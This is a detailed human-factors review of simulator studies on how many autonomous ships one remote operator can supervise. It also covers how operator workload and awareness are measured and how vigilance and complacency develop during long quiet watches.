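All three operators spent a larger share of their time on the chart after the first breakdown, perhaps because they had learned that the view ahead could disappear. But this change was much smaller than the differences between operators. Operator 2, who had the most experience with ships and the simulator, hardly used the chart in the first part, while operator 1 divided attention almost equally among three screens. Without scored questions, nobody can tell which habit gave better situation awareness. Designers shouldn't assume that there is one correct way to divide attention among screens, even for a single ship.

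### Timing responses and measuring distances

Performance measures record what happened to the ships. Detection time runs from the start of a problem to the first sign that the operator has noticed it, such as a click or a spoken remark. Response time runs from the same point to the first useful action. The two can differ a lot when an operator sees an alarm immediately but is busy with another ship.

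The closest point of approach is the smallest distance between two ships as they pass. It can be forecast from the other ship's position *r* and velocity *v*, both relative to one's own ship. If both ships keep their course and speed, they will be closest at time *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|², at a distance of |*r* + *vt*|. For example, a ship heads north at 12 knots. Another, four nautical miles to the east and three to the north, heads west at the same speed. They will be closest in 17.5 minutes, about 0.7 nautical miles apart. An experimenter can compare that forecast with the distance at which the ships passed.

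The distance between ships measures safety more directly than any questionnaire does. But good automation can keep ships well apart even while the operator is asleep, so situation awareness has to be measured separately. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, finds only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

### Where the measures fail with several ships

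Averages hide short peaks in workload. Suppose an operator's workload is 30 out of 100 throughout a ten-minute test, except for ten seconds when two ships need an answer at the same time and it reaches 100. The average is only 31, even though whether a third ship can be added may depend on those ten seconds. Heart-rate variability has the same problem, since researchers usually calculate it over minutes.

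A self-report completed after a test misses the peak in workload because the operator has to combine the quiet and busy periods into one answer. The operator also knows by then how the test turned out. Replaying the task can help. NASA reports that little information was lost in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation when people gave their ratings afterwards while watching a reconstruction of the task. An experimenter could pause the replay after each event and ask for a rating of that event alone.

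An operator who is well aware of one ship may not be aware of another, and a combined score can hide this. If she answers five SAGAT questions about each of three ships and gets 12 of the 15 right, she scores 80%. But she may have got all ten right for two ships and only two of five for the third, which could be the one at risk of running aground. Eye tracking can mislead in a similar way, because an operator can spend all her time looking at the right kind of screen for the wrong ship.

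Average response times can be misleading. In the invented watch, the operator responded to the barge at once, and a colleague took over the bulk carrier four minutes after its alarm, so the average is two minutes. That average leaves out the container ship, because nobody answered its request before the countdown ran out.

The measures also disagree. The students in Li and colleagues' study became sleepier during the first one and a half to two hours of each watch, but their NASA-TLX ratings showed no significant trend over time. A centre that relied on NASA-TLX alone would have missed the change. Averaging such conflicting results into one index makes little sense, because an operator may be drowsy and underworked, which requires a different remedy from overload.

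### What to record for each ship

A test with several ships should therefore keep a separate record for each one. The following would be a reasonable minimum:

| Record for each ship | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Times at which a problem began, the operator noticed it, acted and finished | Whether the delay came from not noticing or from being busy elsewhere |
| Every request that nobody answered in time | Failures that average response times leave out |
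| Longest period without a look at the ship's displays | How long the operator neglected the ship |
| SAGAT answers, scored separately | Whether the operator had lost track of this ship or confused it with another |
| Closest approach to other vessels and to shallow water, and the result of a rerun without the operator | Whether the operator made the ship safer |
| Workload rating for each event, given during a replay | Which events caused the peaks |

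Heart rate and pupil size can't be divided among ships, but the experimenter can match them to event times to see what was happening at each peak. The results should include the worst-served ship in every run as well as the average. Otherwise, readers could conclude from a good average that one person can supervise three ships, even if the operator looked after two perfectly and forgot the third.

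## What happened in simulators when one operator was given more ships?

People who supervised several simulated ships generally reported more workload than people who supervised one, and in the largest experiment they were also more likely to take over too late. But none of the experiments described here showed how many ships one person can safely supervise. Those that compared fleet sizes tested only two or three sizes, mostly with a handful of people at each.

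### MUNIN tested six ships without a comparison

MacKinnon and colleagues tested MUNIN's hypothesis of six ships per operator in three rounds of simulator trials, two in Warnemünde (September 2014 and February 2015) and one at Chalmers University in Gothenburg (May 2015).

In the first two rounds, the operator's desk had dashboards for six ships, but only one ship at a time had a problem, so the test was easier than the hypothesis required. In one scenario another vessel failed to give way, in a second the engine's injection pump broke down, and in a third the operator helped the captain bring a ship to the team that would board it.

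Even single problems caused operators trouble. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-day session in which four master mariners and an engineer took turns at the different jobs in the centre. One operator missed an alarm because he had several tasks to do and was focusing on only one. Another alarm nearly went unnoticed on the screen, and a participant said that "if there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Some alarms came too late to give operators enough time to react. Each scenario ran once, with one person at the operator's desk, so the session could reveal faults in the design but not how often operators would fail.

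The researchers added the third round during the project to find out whether an operator could cope with two events at once. In three of its six scenarios, all the alerts came from one ship, and in the other three they came from two ships. The alerts were yellow flags, red flags or a mixture, and the operator also had to answer radio calls and deal with office work.

MacKinnon and colleagues write that the participants generally did well and found sensible ways to decide what to deal with first. Concentration was rated highest of the ten SART scales, and parallel events demanded more attention. However, the report doesn't give the number of participants in this round, their response times or counts of missed alarms. Its verdict on two simultaneous events is "inconclusive due to limited data analysis", with "provisionally not declined" in brackets. The executive summary is more positive, saying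 the tests show that the six-ship hypothesis cannot be declined.

"Not declined" is weak support here. The hypothesis about two events required "adequate" control, situation awareness and workload, but the report doesn't define a level at which any of these would have been inadequate. Nobody did the same tasks with one or two ships, so we can't tell how the other ships affected the operator. The project did reject one hypothesis, that an operator in the situation room could steer a ship precisely with the remote manoeuvring system, mainly because participants hadn't had enough practice with the ship's handling and the system's functions were limited. This matters for the six-ship plan because a ship in difficulty is likely to be handled from that room.

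A later paper on MUNIN trials, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018), had less encouraging results. It found slow decisions and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer even when it is wrong, among six participants acting as shore operators. The MUNIN trials give some reason to think that experienced mariners can sort out alerts from two ships in a simulator, but they don't support one operator supervising six ships.

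### One, three or six ships at MARIN

Arholm's (2019) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, provides a direct comparison. It describes MUNIN's monitoring routine as five minutes on each ship followed by half an hour of watching all six, which leaves more slack than the ten-minute checks that Jung and colleagues report. Arholm ran his own experiment at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, with a desk modelled on MUNIN's.

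His 13 participants were men aged 21 to 72, including students, current and former mariners, and staff from the Port of Rotterdam's vessel traffic service. Four supervised one ship, four supervised three and five supervised six. Each person worked through four half-hour scenarios with medium-sized cargo ships off the Netherlands and Barcelona. The first scenario had no planned incident, so that participants would come to trust the automation. The other three contained a breach of the collision regulations, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure.

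| Average | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (lower means lighter) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Own rating of situation awareness (lower means better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Reaction time to incidents | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |
| Closest approach in the fastest incident | 0.11 nautical miles | 0.03 nautical miles | 0.02 nautical miles |

The number of ships accounted for about half of the variation in the workload ratings (η² = 0.51, p = 0.027) and slightly less of the variation in the awareness ratings (η² = 0.47, p = 0.041). Small samples inflate η², and a standard correction (omega squared) lowers these figures to about 0.40 and 0.35, which are still large effects.

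When Arholm compared the groups in pairs, only the difference between one ship and six was statistically significant. This does not show that three ships are as easy as one. Average workload rose by 0.78 points from one ship to three and by only another 0.08 from three to six. This suggests that most of the increase came with the move from one ship to several, but the groups were too small to confirm it.

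Doubling the fleet from three ships to six may have added so little to the workload operators felt because those with six stopped watching some of them. An operator who has forgotten a ship doesn't feel any extra workload from it. Arholm saw everyone with more than one ship concentrate too much on a single ship at some point and leave the others unwatched.

The two ratings also correlated at 0.94, so it is safer to count them as one finding than as two. The awareness ratings had no significant relationship with how close the ships came to other vessels. Reaction time had a significant relationship with that distance in the fastest incident, where people who reacted sooner kept farther away (r = −0.82 in the text of the thesis, although one of its tables has −0.67).

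Reaction times and distances did not differ significantly between the groups, and the operators with three ships reacted fastest. This is poor evidence that six ships are as safe as one. Reaction times varied greatly within each group, and Arholm had lost two eye-tracking recordings, which left four people per group for this comparison. The fastest incident was also so hard that extra ships could not have made the results much worse. Most participants ran aground or collided in it, and even with a single ship the average closest approach was only about 200 metres.

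The unplanned accidents are more informative about supervising a fleet. Twice in the scenario with no planned incident, a participant with six ships took manual control of one to slow it down, left it to look at the others, and came back to find it aground. He could not change a ship's speed while leaving its steering to the automation. The desk also made it hard to see which ships were in manual mode, because the operator had to check them one at a time.

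Other participants took control of the wrong ship. When an operator selected a ship in the status display, the radar and the conning display (which shows speed, heading and weather) switched to that ship, but the control window stayed on the previous one. Seven participants complained about this mismatch, nearly all of them with more than one ship, and it led to at least one grounding. Arholm calls the problem "ship confusion", by analogy with pilots' confusion about which mode their autopilot is in.

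These failures come partly from the number of ships and partly from the design of the control desk. A better control window would probably have prevented some of the groundings, even with the same number of ships. The alarm design also made matters worse. Arholm had left out sounds and pop-up messages so that participants wouldn't rely on them, and the rudder failure appeared only as a colour change in the corner of a side screen. Participants took 55 seconds on average to react to it.

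Distrust of the automation may have exaggerated the effect of adding ships. In the head-on encounter, only two participants waited long enough for the ship to avoid the other vessel by itself, and the rest took manual control. Some tried to steer almost the whole fleet by hand, which is feasible with one ship but not with six. On the other hand, most participants thought the traffic was too light, and heavier traffic might have produced a larger effect.

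Arholm thinks one ship may be the limit for that desk, but he doesn't conclude that it is the limit in general. He points out that people with one ship tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. When he asked how many ships one operator could safely handle, the answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

### One ferry or three, with 20 or 60 seconds to act

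The largest of these experiments took place at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, recruited 32 people and varied five things at once:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of ferries | One or three |
| Quiet monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes |
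| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or not |
| Background | Navigator or gamer |

Each person handled two events. In the first, the automation detected the danger and handed over control, and in the second the operator had to detect it. Operators performed worse when they had three ferries, when they had little time and when they had no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The longer monitoring period affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance.

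*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used data from the experiment to study a collision scenario in detail. The ferry was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim at three knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry stopped to let it pass, which put the ferry in the path of a second boat. The automation couldn't avoid this collision, so the second boat would hit the ferry unless the operator took control in time. In half of the conditions, a message warned the operator that the ferry needed help.

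These are the shares of operators who took over before the collision:

| Time available | Warning | One ferry | Three ferries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | No | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | No | 100% | 100% |

With 20 seconds available, the average success rate was about 88% for one ferry and 38% for three. With 60 seconds, it was no lower with three ferries than with one. Overall, supervising three ferries significantly affected takeover time (p = 0.035), but the evidence was stronger for the effects of the warning (p = 0.007) and especially the time available (p < 0.0001).

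So how much two extra ferries hurt performance depended on how quickly the operator had to act. This makes sense if an operator with three ferries mainly needs longer to notice which one is in danger and switch to its view. That delay doesn't matter when she has a minute to act, but it can use up most of a 20-second window. A warning shortens the search, and in this table operators with three ferries and a warning did as well as operators with one ferry and no warning.

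The table looks more precise than it is. If the participants were spread evenly, each of its eight combinations had only four people, so the 0% means that none of four operators took over in time. Equal groups would also imply six late takeovers in total, but Cheng and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they excluded ten sessions because the collision came before the takeover. The direction of the effects is believable, but the percentages could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

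The amount of traffic also changed with the number of ferries. Operators with one ferry had fewer than ten other boats around, while operators with three had fifteen, so some of the fall in performance may come from the traffic. Kari and colleagues' EEG study has a similar flaw. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of adding a ferry, but the combined effect may still be relevant to an owner, because three real ferries would meet more boats than one.

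Once operators had taken control, the number of ferries had no significant effect on how well they steered. This suggests that the problem lies in getting to the right ferry rather than in handling it. But the analysis of manual steering leaves out sessions that had already ended in a collision, so it may be missing the operators who struggled most with three ferries.

Whether operators had monitored for 5 or 30 minutes had no significant effect on how quickly they took over (p = 0.16). Monitoring time was related to how well they steered, but partly in an unexpected direction. Cheng and colleagues rated the steering as good if the ferry stayed further from both boats than the combined length of ferry and boat, about 15 metres. Among operators who had 20 seconds to act and got as far as steering, half steered well after 30 minutes of monitoring and none did after five. With so few people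 in each group, this is more likely to be chance than a benefit of longer monitoring.

The comparison between gamers and navigators also shows how unstable results from 32 people can be. In a 2023 preprint with the same title as the later article, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng reported that gamers had an advantage when skill was combined with the number of vessels and decision support. According to the published abstract, neither group excelled. The five factors had two levels each, which gives 32 possible combinations, as many as there were participants. An apparent interaction between three of the factors therefore depends on very few people.

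Even so, this is the most useful of the experiments, because participants could act and the outcome was whether they avoided a collision. Its numbers are for a slow ferry in a narrow canal. Sixty seconds may be plenty of time to stop such a ferry but far too little to turn a loaded bulk carrier.

### Where navigators looked when three ships crossed the Oslofjord

In the NTNU data, operators with three ferries took over later, but the data don't show where they were looking before then. The Norwegian project Land-based Operation of Autonomous Ships (LOAS) used eye tracking to study where operators looked. Kongsberg Maritime, the Institute for Energy Technology and NTNU took part.

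The LOAS study *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) found higher workload with three ships than with one in simulator exercises with gamers and navigators. The layout of the displays affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some layouts were particularly hard for the gamers. These findings agree with Arholm's ratings and with his suspicion that the workstation matters as well as the number of ships.

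In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) asked eight people to supervise three simulated ships crossing the fjord between Moss and Horten at the same time. The study had no one-ship condition. Four participants worked for a ferry company and four for the Norwegian vessel traffic service. All had trained as navigators and knew the fjord, and they averaged 22 years of maritime experience. The crossing lasted about 12 minutes, in daylight and haze, with pleasure boats nearby and large ships passing north and south.

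The participants watched a recording, so they couldn't change what happened. They said aloud what they noticed and when they would have taken control, and they could make simulated radio calls. A large central screen showed a map of the crossing, a second showed a wider map, and a third showed the camera view from each ship.

Six people produced usable gaze recordings. Five of them spent between 60% and 90% of their time looking at the maps, and the sixth spent 55% looking at the cameras. Everyone looked mainly at the map for the first minute, presumably to work out where the ships were. After that, each person divided their attention differently, much as the three operators did in Kawashima and colleagues' study of a single ship.

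This pattern changed about nine minutes into the recording, when a pleasure boat named John came onto a collision course with one of the ships, ASKO 2. All four people with usable data for this period shifted their attention towards the camera pictures, and three of them went back to the map after the boat turned away. In the interviews, participants said they had used the video to confirm what the map showed. Yet according to the scenario description, the boat was visible on the map but not in the ship's camera view. If so, the video couldn't have confirmed that the boat was there.

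Five of the six people with usable recordings kept their gaze close to ASKO 2 and the boat during the encounter, and the sixth looked around more widely. Høstmark and colleagues say this may have been attention tunnelling, in which a person fixes on one problem and misses others. But a good navigator would also concentrate on an imminent collision, so whether it was a mistake depends on what was happening to the other two ships.

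About a minute after the encounter in the recording ended, another of the ships, ASKO 1, failed to slow down as it approached its berth and hit the dock at ten knots. The most useful results for a centre with several ships would be how many participants saw this coming and whether those who had concentrated on ASKO 2 saw it later than the person who hadn't, but the paper reports neither. Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, but the paper gives no scores. The study does provide a promising way to measure attention, and evidence that experienced people divide it differently when they supervise the same three ships.

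### Does the Japanese replay experiment contradict the others?

An experiment in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, reported in June 2026, seems to conflict with the workload increases at MARIN and in LOAS. It used replays with four ships, and the operators' workload stayed stable while their gaze followed congestion. If four ships don't raise workload, poor displays might explain the earlier increases.

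The results probably conflict less than they appear to. Operators only watch a replay, and much of the difficulty in the other experiments came from having to act. At NTNU, operators with three ferries ran out of time to take control. At MARIN, ships ran aground because someone had taken control of them and then turned to another ship. Neither can happen in a replay, because the operator's actions don't affect the ships.

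Stable workload with four ships is also consistent with a large increase in workload between one ship and several. Arholm's workload ratings hardly changed between three ships and six, so without his one-ship group, he would have found stable workload too. To contradict him, an experiment would have to show that the same people find four ships no harder to supervise than one.

The gaze result makes sense, because congested water is where an operator is most likely to find two ships on a collision course. But a rudder can fail in an empty sea, and an operator who concentrates on the traffic may be slow to notice. She would feel no extra workload from the ship she wasn't watching, so her workload could stay level while her awareness of that ship got worse.

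There may still be a real difference, because automation and displays have improved since 2019, and good ones might keep the workload of routine monitoring fairly flat up to four ships. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that an operator watching four ships can rescue one of them in time.

### Newer trials with larger fleets

*Foundation models on the bridge* (December 2025), one of two more recent trials, tested the handover of a single vessel at sea. The researchers asked five experts to imagine being a captain responsible for ten ferries, and the experts then overrode the automation of one real research vessel. The other nine ferries existed only in the instructions, so the study did not test whether one person can supervise ten.

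In two days of simulation at MARIN, 12 naval professionals together operated a future frigate and four uncrewed vessels, trying two ways of working. They sat at different locations, connected by headsets, and had to deal with unexpected events. Because they shared the work, the trial is better suited to studying how a team divides its work than how many vessels one person can supervise.

### The experiments side by side

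| Experiment | Ships per operator | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIN, third round (MacKinnon and colleagues) | 6, with alerts from one or two | Live simulation with radio calls and office work | Inconclusive for two events at once |
| MARIN (Arholm) | 1, 3 or 6 | 13 people, four half-hour scenarios, manual control possible | Higher workload and lower self-rated awareness with more ships; no significant difference in reaction time or distance |
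| NTNU (Veitch and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) | 1 or 3 | 32 people, 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring, manual control possible | Later takeovers with three ferries; all in time with 60 seconds |
| LOAS workload study (Kaarstad and colleagues) | 1 or 3 | Simulator exercises with gamers and navigators | Higher workload with three ships |
| LOAS eye tracking (Høstmark and colleagues) | 3 | Eight people, one 12-minute recording, no control | Mostly map use, with a shift to video in a near-collision |
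| MEGURI2040 | 4 | Replay, no control | Stable workload; gaze followed congestion |

### Why none of this gives a maximum

Finding the maximum number of ships one operator can supervise requires a standard that operators meet with that number and fail with one more. None of these experiments set such a standard. They tested whether adding ships made things worse, which can happen without the larger number being unsafe. An operator might feel busier with three ships and still handle every problem in time, as the participants at NTNU did when they had 60 seconds.

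That last result can't establish that three ferries are safe. If the groups were equal, eight people supervised three ferries with 60 seconds available, and all eight took over in time. But if the true failure rate were 31%, eight people in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out such a rate at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of takeovers fail, an experimenter would need about 300 takeovers without a failure, far more than in all the experiments in the table combined.

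The scenarios were short, and something usually went wrong. Someone who comes to a laboratory for an afternoon expects an incident and looks out for it. On a real watch, hours or days may pass without one, so detection times from the simulator are probably optimistic. The participants were also new to the job. Arholm's had 20 minutes of familiarisation, and an operator with a year's practice on the same three ships might do considerably better.

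Most of the experiments also tested one incident at a time. Only MUNIN's third round deliberately combined alerts from two ships, and MUNIN had no firm result for that part. An operator who can rescue any one of three ships may still lose one if two need her at once, so success in single incidents sets at best an upper limit on how many ships she can supervise.

Prototype displays have the opposite effect and can make a fleet look harder to supervise than it is. Some of the groundings at MARIN would probably not have happened if the control window had followed the selected ship, and an audible alarm might have shortened the 55-second reaction to the rudder failure. Adding a margin to the results can't correct for both effects, because nobody has measured whether clumsy displays distort the results more than unrealistic alertness, which makes a fleet look easier to supervise.

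## What do long quiet watches do to an operator?

On long quiet watches, operators miss more problems and react more slowly to the ones they notice. Much of this decline happens within the first half hour. The effect is probably larger than the one measured in the short simulator experiments with several ships.

The loss has two main sources. Attention to rare signals fades as a watch goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement. People also stop checking automation that keeps working, which researchers call complacency. Either can put an operator out of the loop even when she has all the right screens in front of her. Giving her more ships to keep her busy is unlikely to help when the ocean is quiet.

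### Mackworth's clock test

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could work before they began to miss targets. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this with a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip.

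Detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Performance recovered fully after a half-hour break.

Mackworth also had some participants wait for a telephone message while they watched the clock, which made their performance worse overall. But it improved sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. He told others to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display was due to enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. Calling a remote operator when the ship reaches a risky stretch of water may therefore help more than a briefing about it before the watch.

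*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75% during the watch, and in the other two from around 70% to a little over 50%. The size of the loss depends on the task.

### Why people start to miss things

An operator may miss a slowly warming bearing because she can no longer tell its temperature reading from a normal one. Or she may see that the reading is a little high but have become less willing to call it a fault. She may also not be looking at the reading.

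Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in how many signals people detect as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* finds good evidence that people become less willing to report a signal, and growing evidence of lapses in which they stop attending altogether. Researchers still disagree about whether people also get worse at telling signals from background, because the usual calculations can show a spurious decline when false alarms are very rare.

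People may grow more reluctant to report signals during a watch because they learn how rare the signals are. Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which the review describes, suggests that they start out expecting too many and then adjust. If that is right, an operator whose ships hardly ever fail will learn to dismiss doubtful readings.

Researchers agree less about why attention lapses, and the main theories have different implications for how many ships one operator should supervise. One theory is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the operator can restore them, so more ships would exhaust her sooner. Another is that the task is so dull that her mind wanders, in which case more events might help.

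A third theory, from Mark Young and Neville Stanton, is that attention shrinks to fit the demand. They developed it to explain underload, the state of having so little to do that performance suffers. Suppose an emergency requires 80 units of attention and the operator can normally muster 100. After an hour with almost nothing to do she may have only 60, and an emergency that she could normally handle overloads her. (The numbers are invented, since nobody can measure attention in units like these.)

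A US Army experiment gives some support to the theories that attention declines because demand is low. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 soldiers watch a map in a drone simulator and respond to changes and threats. Each soldier did two hours with four events a minute and two hours with 19. At the lower rate, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to roughly 80% after half an hour, and stayed there. At the higher rate, it averaged about 91%, with no significant decline.

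However, the analysis that combined the two conditions found no significant effect on accuracy, so the evidence for a difference between them is weaker than it looks. When the soldiers returned for a second session, their accuracy declined in the busy condition too. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain everything and that several causes often operate at once. That also seems the safest reading of these results.

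### Why people stop checking automation that works

The classic experiment on complacency used a simple flight simulation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, managing the fuel in two tanks by hand, and supervising an automated system that monitored four gauges.

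Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. The automation normally detected a fault and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that the pointer had shifted and press a key. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

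People whose automation kept changing soon detected more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose automation stayed constant detected far fewer and did not catch up. When the experimenters switched the automation off in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

The effect in this experiment came from the automation behaving the same way all the time. Among people with constant automation, detection did not differ significantly between those who had to catch two faults every ten minutes and those who had to catch seven, so the experiment does not show that people notice rarer failures less often. The broader claim has other support. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles with no new measurements, draws on work by Endsley to argue that people pay less attention to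 automation as it becomes more reliable, and so find it harder to step in.

Another result matters more for how many ships one operator can supervise. In two experiments with 40 people in all, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that participants detected the automation's failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Participants became complacent when they had other work to do.

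An operator with several ships always has other work available. If one ship is in coastal traffic and two are in open water, the quiet two are much like the automated gauges, because they have run reliably all week and the third ship needs attention more urgently. So an operator with one ship is mainly at risk from the vigilance decrement, while an operator with three may suffer from the decrement when all three are quiet and from complacency when one gets busy.

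### Four hours with four unmanned vehicles

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) tested conditions closer to a quiet watch over a fleet. Thirty people each supervised a simulated boat and three simulated aircraft for four hours. The automation planned the vehicles' movements and prompted them for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants also had to find hidden targets, one of which became detectable each hour, and approve the destruction of hostile ones.

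They sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and were free to talk, eat, read and use their phones. The researchers filmed them and classified what they were doing:

| State | Average share of the four hours |
|---|---|
| Attending only to the simulation | 34% |
| Watching it while doing something else, such as eating | 22% |
| Not watching it | 44% |

Attention to the simulation fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. But Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to system-generated events generally got shorter, perhaps because people were still learning the system.

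The required work took less than 2% of the time on average, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. (MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives 5%.) But people kept themselves busy for about 11% of the time, mostly by ordering extra searches and new plans. This helped them find targets, but it disrupted the automated tracking of targets they had already found. A bored remote operator might similarly interfere with a ship that was following its route well.

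The best performer paid attention only to the simulation for three quarters of the time. The second-best scored 1% lower, although he was distracted for almost a third of the time according to Cummings and colleagues, or about 45% according to Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. He argued about politics with someone in the room for two hours, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour.

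This impressive result doesn't show that distraction is safe on a ship. Forty-two looks an hour is one every 86 seconds. If the looks were brief and evenly spaced, he would catch fewer than one in four unannounced problems that had to be noticed within 20 seconds, and about 70% of those that had to be noticed within 60 seconds. His score depended on finding targets that stayed available for an hour or more, so a one-minute delay barely affected it.

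Performance also varied widely around the average. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five of the 30 destroyed neither in four hours. People who paid more attention tended to do better, though the relationship was only marginally significant (ρ = 0.37, p = 0.056). For a remote operation centre, the worry raised by the five who destroyed neither target outweighs the reassurance offered by the man who could argue and supervise at the same time.

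### Would more ships cure the boredom?

The case for adding ships is that operators have too little to do. Arholm's participants who supervised one ship whistled and took phone calls. In their first session, Kelley's soldiers maintained their accuracy better when events came quickly. People in the four-hour study made work for themselves. These findings suggest that operators want more to do.

But extra ships add very few events when the ships are reliable. In Kelley's quiet condition, the soldiers had four events a minute, or 240 an hour. If each ship gave its operator one event an hour, she would need 240 ships to match even that. (A soldier only had to press a key, so the comparison exaggerates the number of ships, but hardly enough to rescue the idea.)

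Extra ships add monitoring. Suppose each ship needs one two-minute decision in a four-hour watch, and the operator looks at each ship for ten seconds every two minutes in case the automation has missed something.

| Ships | Time spent on decisions | Time spent on checks | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 120 |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 360 |
| 6 | 12 minutes | 120 minutes | 720 |

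Going from one ship to six adds ten minutes of decisions and 100 minutes of watching screens on which almost nothing happens. The operator is busier, but mostly with the kind of work that people are worst at sustaining. In practice, she would probably make fewer checks and supervise each ship less closely, even though no one had decided that she should.

In driving research, too, people monitoring a partly automated car in a 40-minute simulation detected fewer hazards as time went on. They also did worse when the experimenters made monitoring more demanding by varying where hazards could appear and how often events occurred.

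A modest increase in required work may not make people busier. In the four-hour study, the group prompted by the automation every ten minutes was no busier overall than the group prompted every 30 minutes, because everyone filled the gaps with optional work. Adding ships might still help in waters where each ship regularly needs a real decision, but those are also the waters where two ships are most likely to need one at the same time.

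### How much does a laboratory task resemble a ship watch?

Signals in laboratory studies are far more frequent than serious problems at sea. Mackworth's pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, and Parasuraman's participants had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes. A remote operator may go for days without a serious problem. If people adjust to how often signals come, she could miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

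The operator's task is easier in other ways. The pointer's skip was over in a second, and a missed fault on Parasuraman's gauges disappeared after ten seconds. But a ship that drifts off its route stays off it, and the error grows until somebody sees it or an alarm sounds. The operator is therefore more likely to notice the drift late than to miss it completely, and noticing late is acceptable if there is plenty of sea room.

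Researchers also disagree about whether dull equipment causes the vigilance decrement. Wohleber (2019) describes two positions in *Vigilance and Automation*. Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and argues that real workplaces need not copy them. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation itself is the problem, because it turns an active controller into a monitor however good the display is.

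Studies of more realistic tasks, including one with unmanned aircraft, support Warm's side. In another, 52 people spent two hours watching 16 targets on a simulated display for automated air traffic control, and they took longer and longer to detect changes. Good displays may reduce the vigilance decrement on ships, but they can't be counted on to eliminate it.

Direct evidence from remote ship operation is thin. In the NTNU experiment, performance differed only slightly between 5 and 30 minutes of monitoring, but 30 minutes is short compared with a working watch. The students in Li and colleagues' study controlled a ship for four hours and grew sleepier, but each was steering just one ship. Recent work on remote operators has focused on design. The NTNU researcher Jooyoung Park argues in *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that displays should keep operators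 engaged during routine monitoring, but offers no test of how long displays can do this.

### What might keep an operator ready

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining vigilance. Mackworth found that a half-hour break restored performance completely, and much shorter breaks may also help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses.

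Long breaks require more staff, though. If an operator watches four ships for half an hour and then rests for half an hour, a second person has to watch them in between, so the centre really has two ships per operator. There is also a handover every half hour, when the incoming operator must build up a picture of all four ships. Thirty-second pauses avoid both problems, but nobody has shown that they work over a full watch with several ships.

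Rotating an operator between quiet and busy work is cheaper because the operator stays productive. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) suggests planning each shift as a mixture of open ocean, narrow passages and port entrances. Each period would also have an "operator readiness level", to give the ships' automation an estimate of how quickly the operator can respond. In an experiment with simulated drones, people whose workload changed from low to high performed better than people whose workload stayed constant. This offers some indirect support, but the experiment didn't test Porathe's schedule. A port entrance also may not be available when an operator starts to flag.

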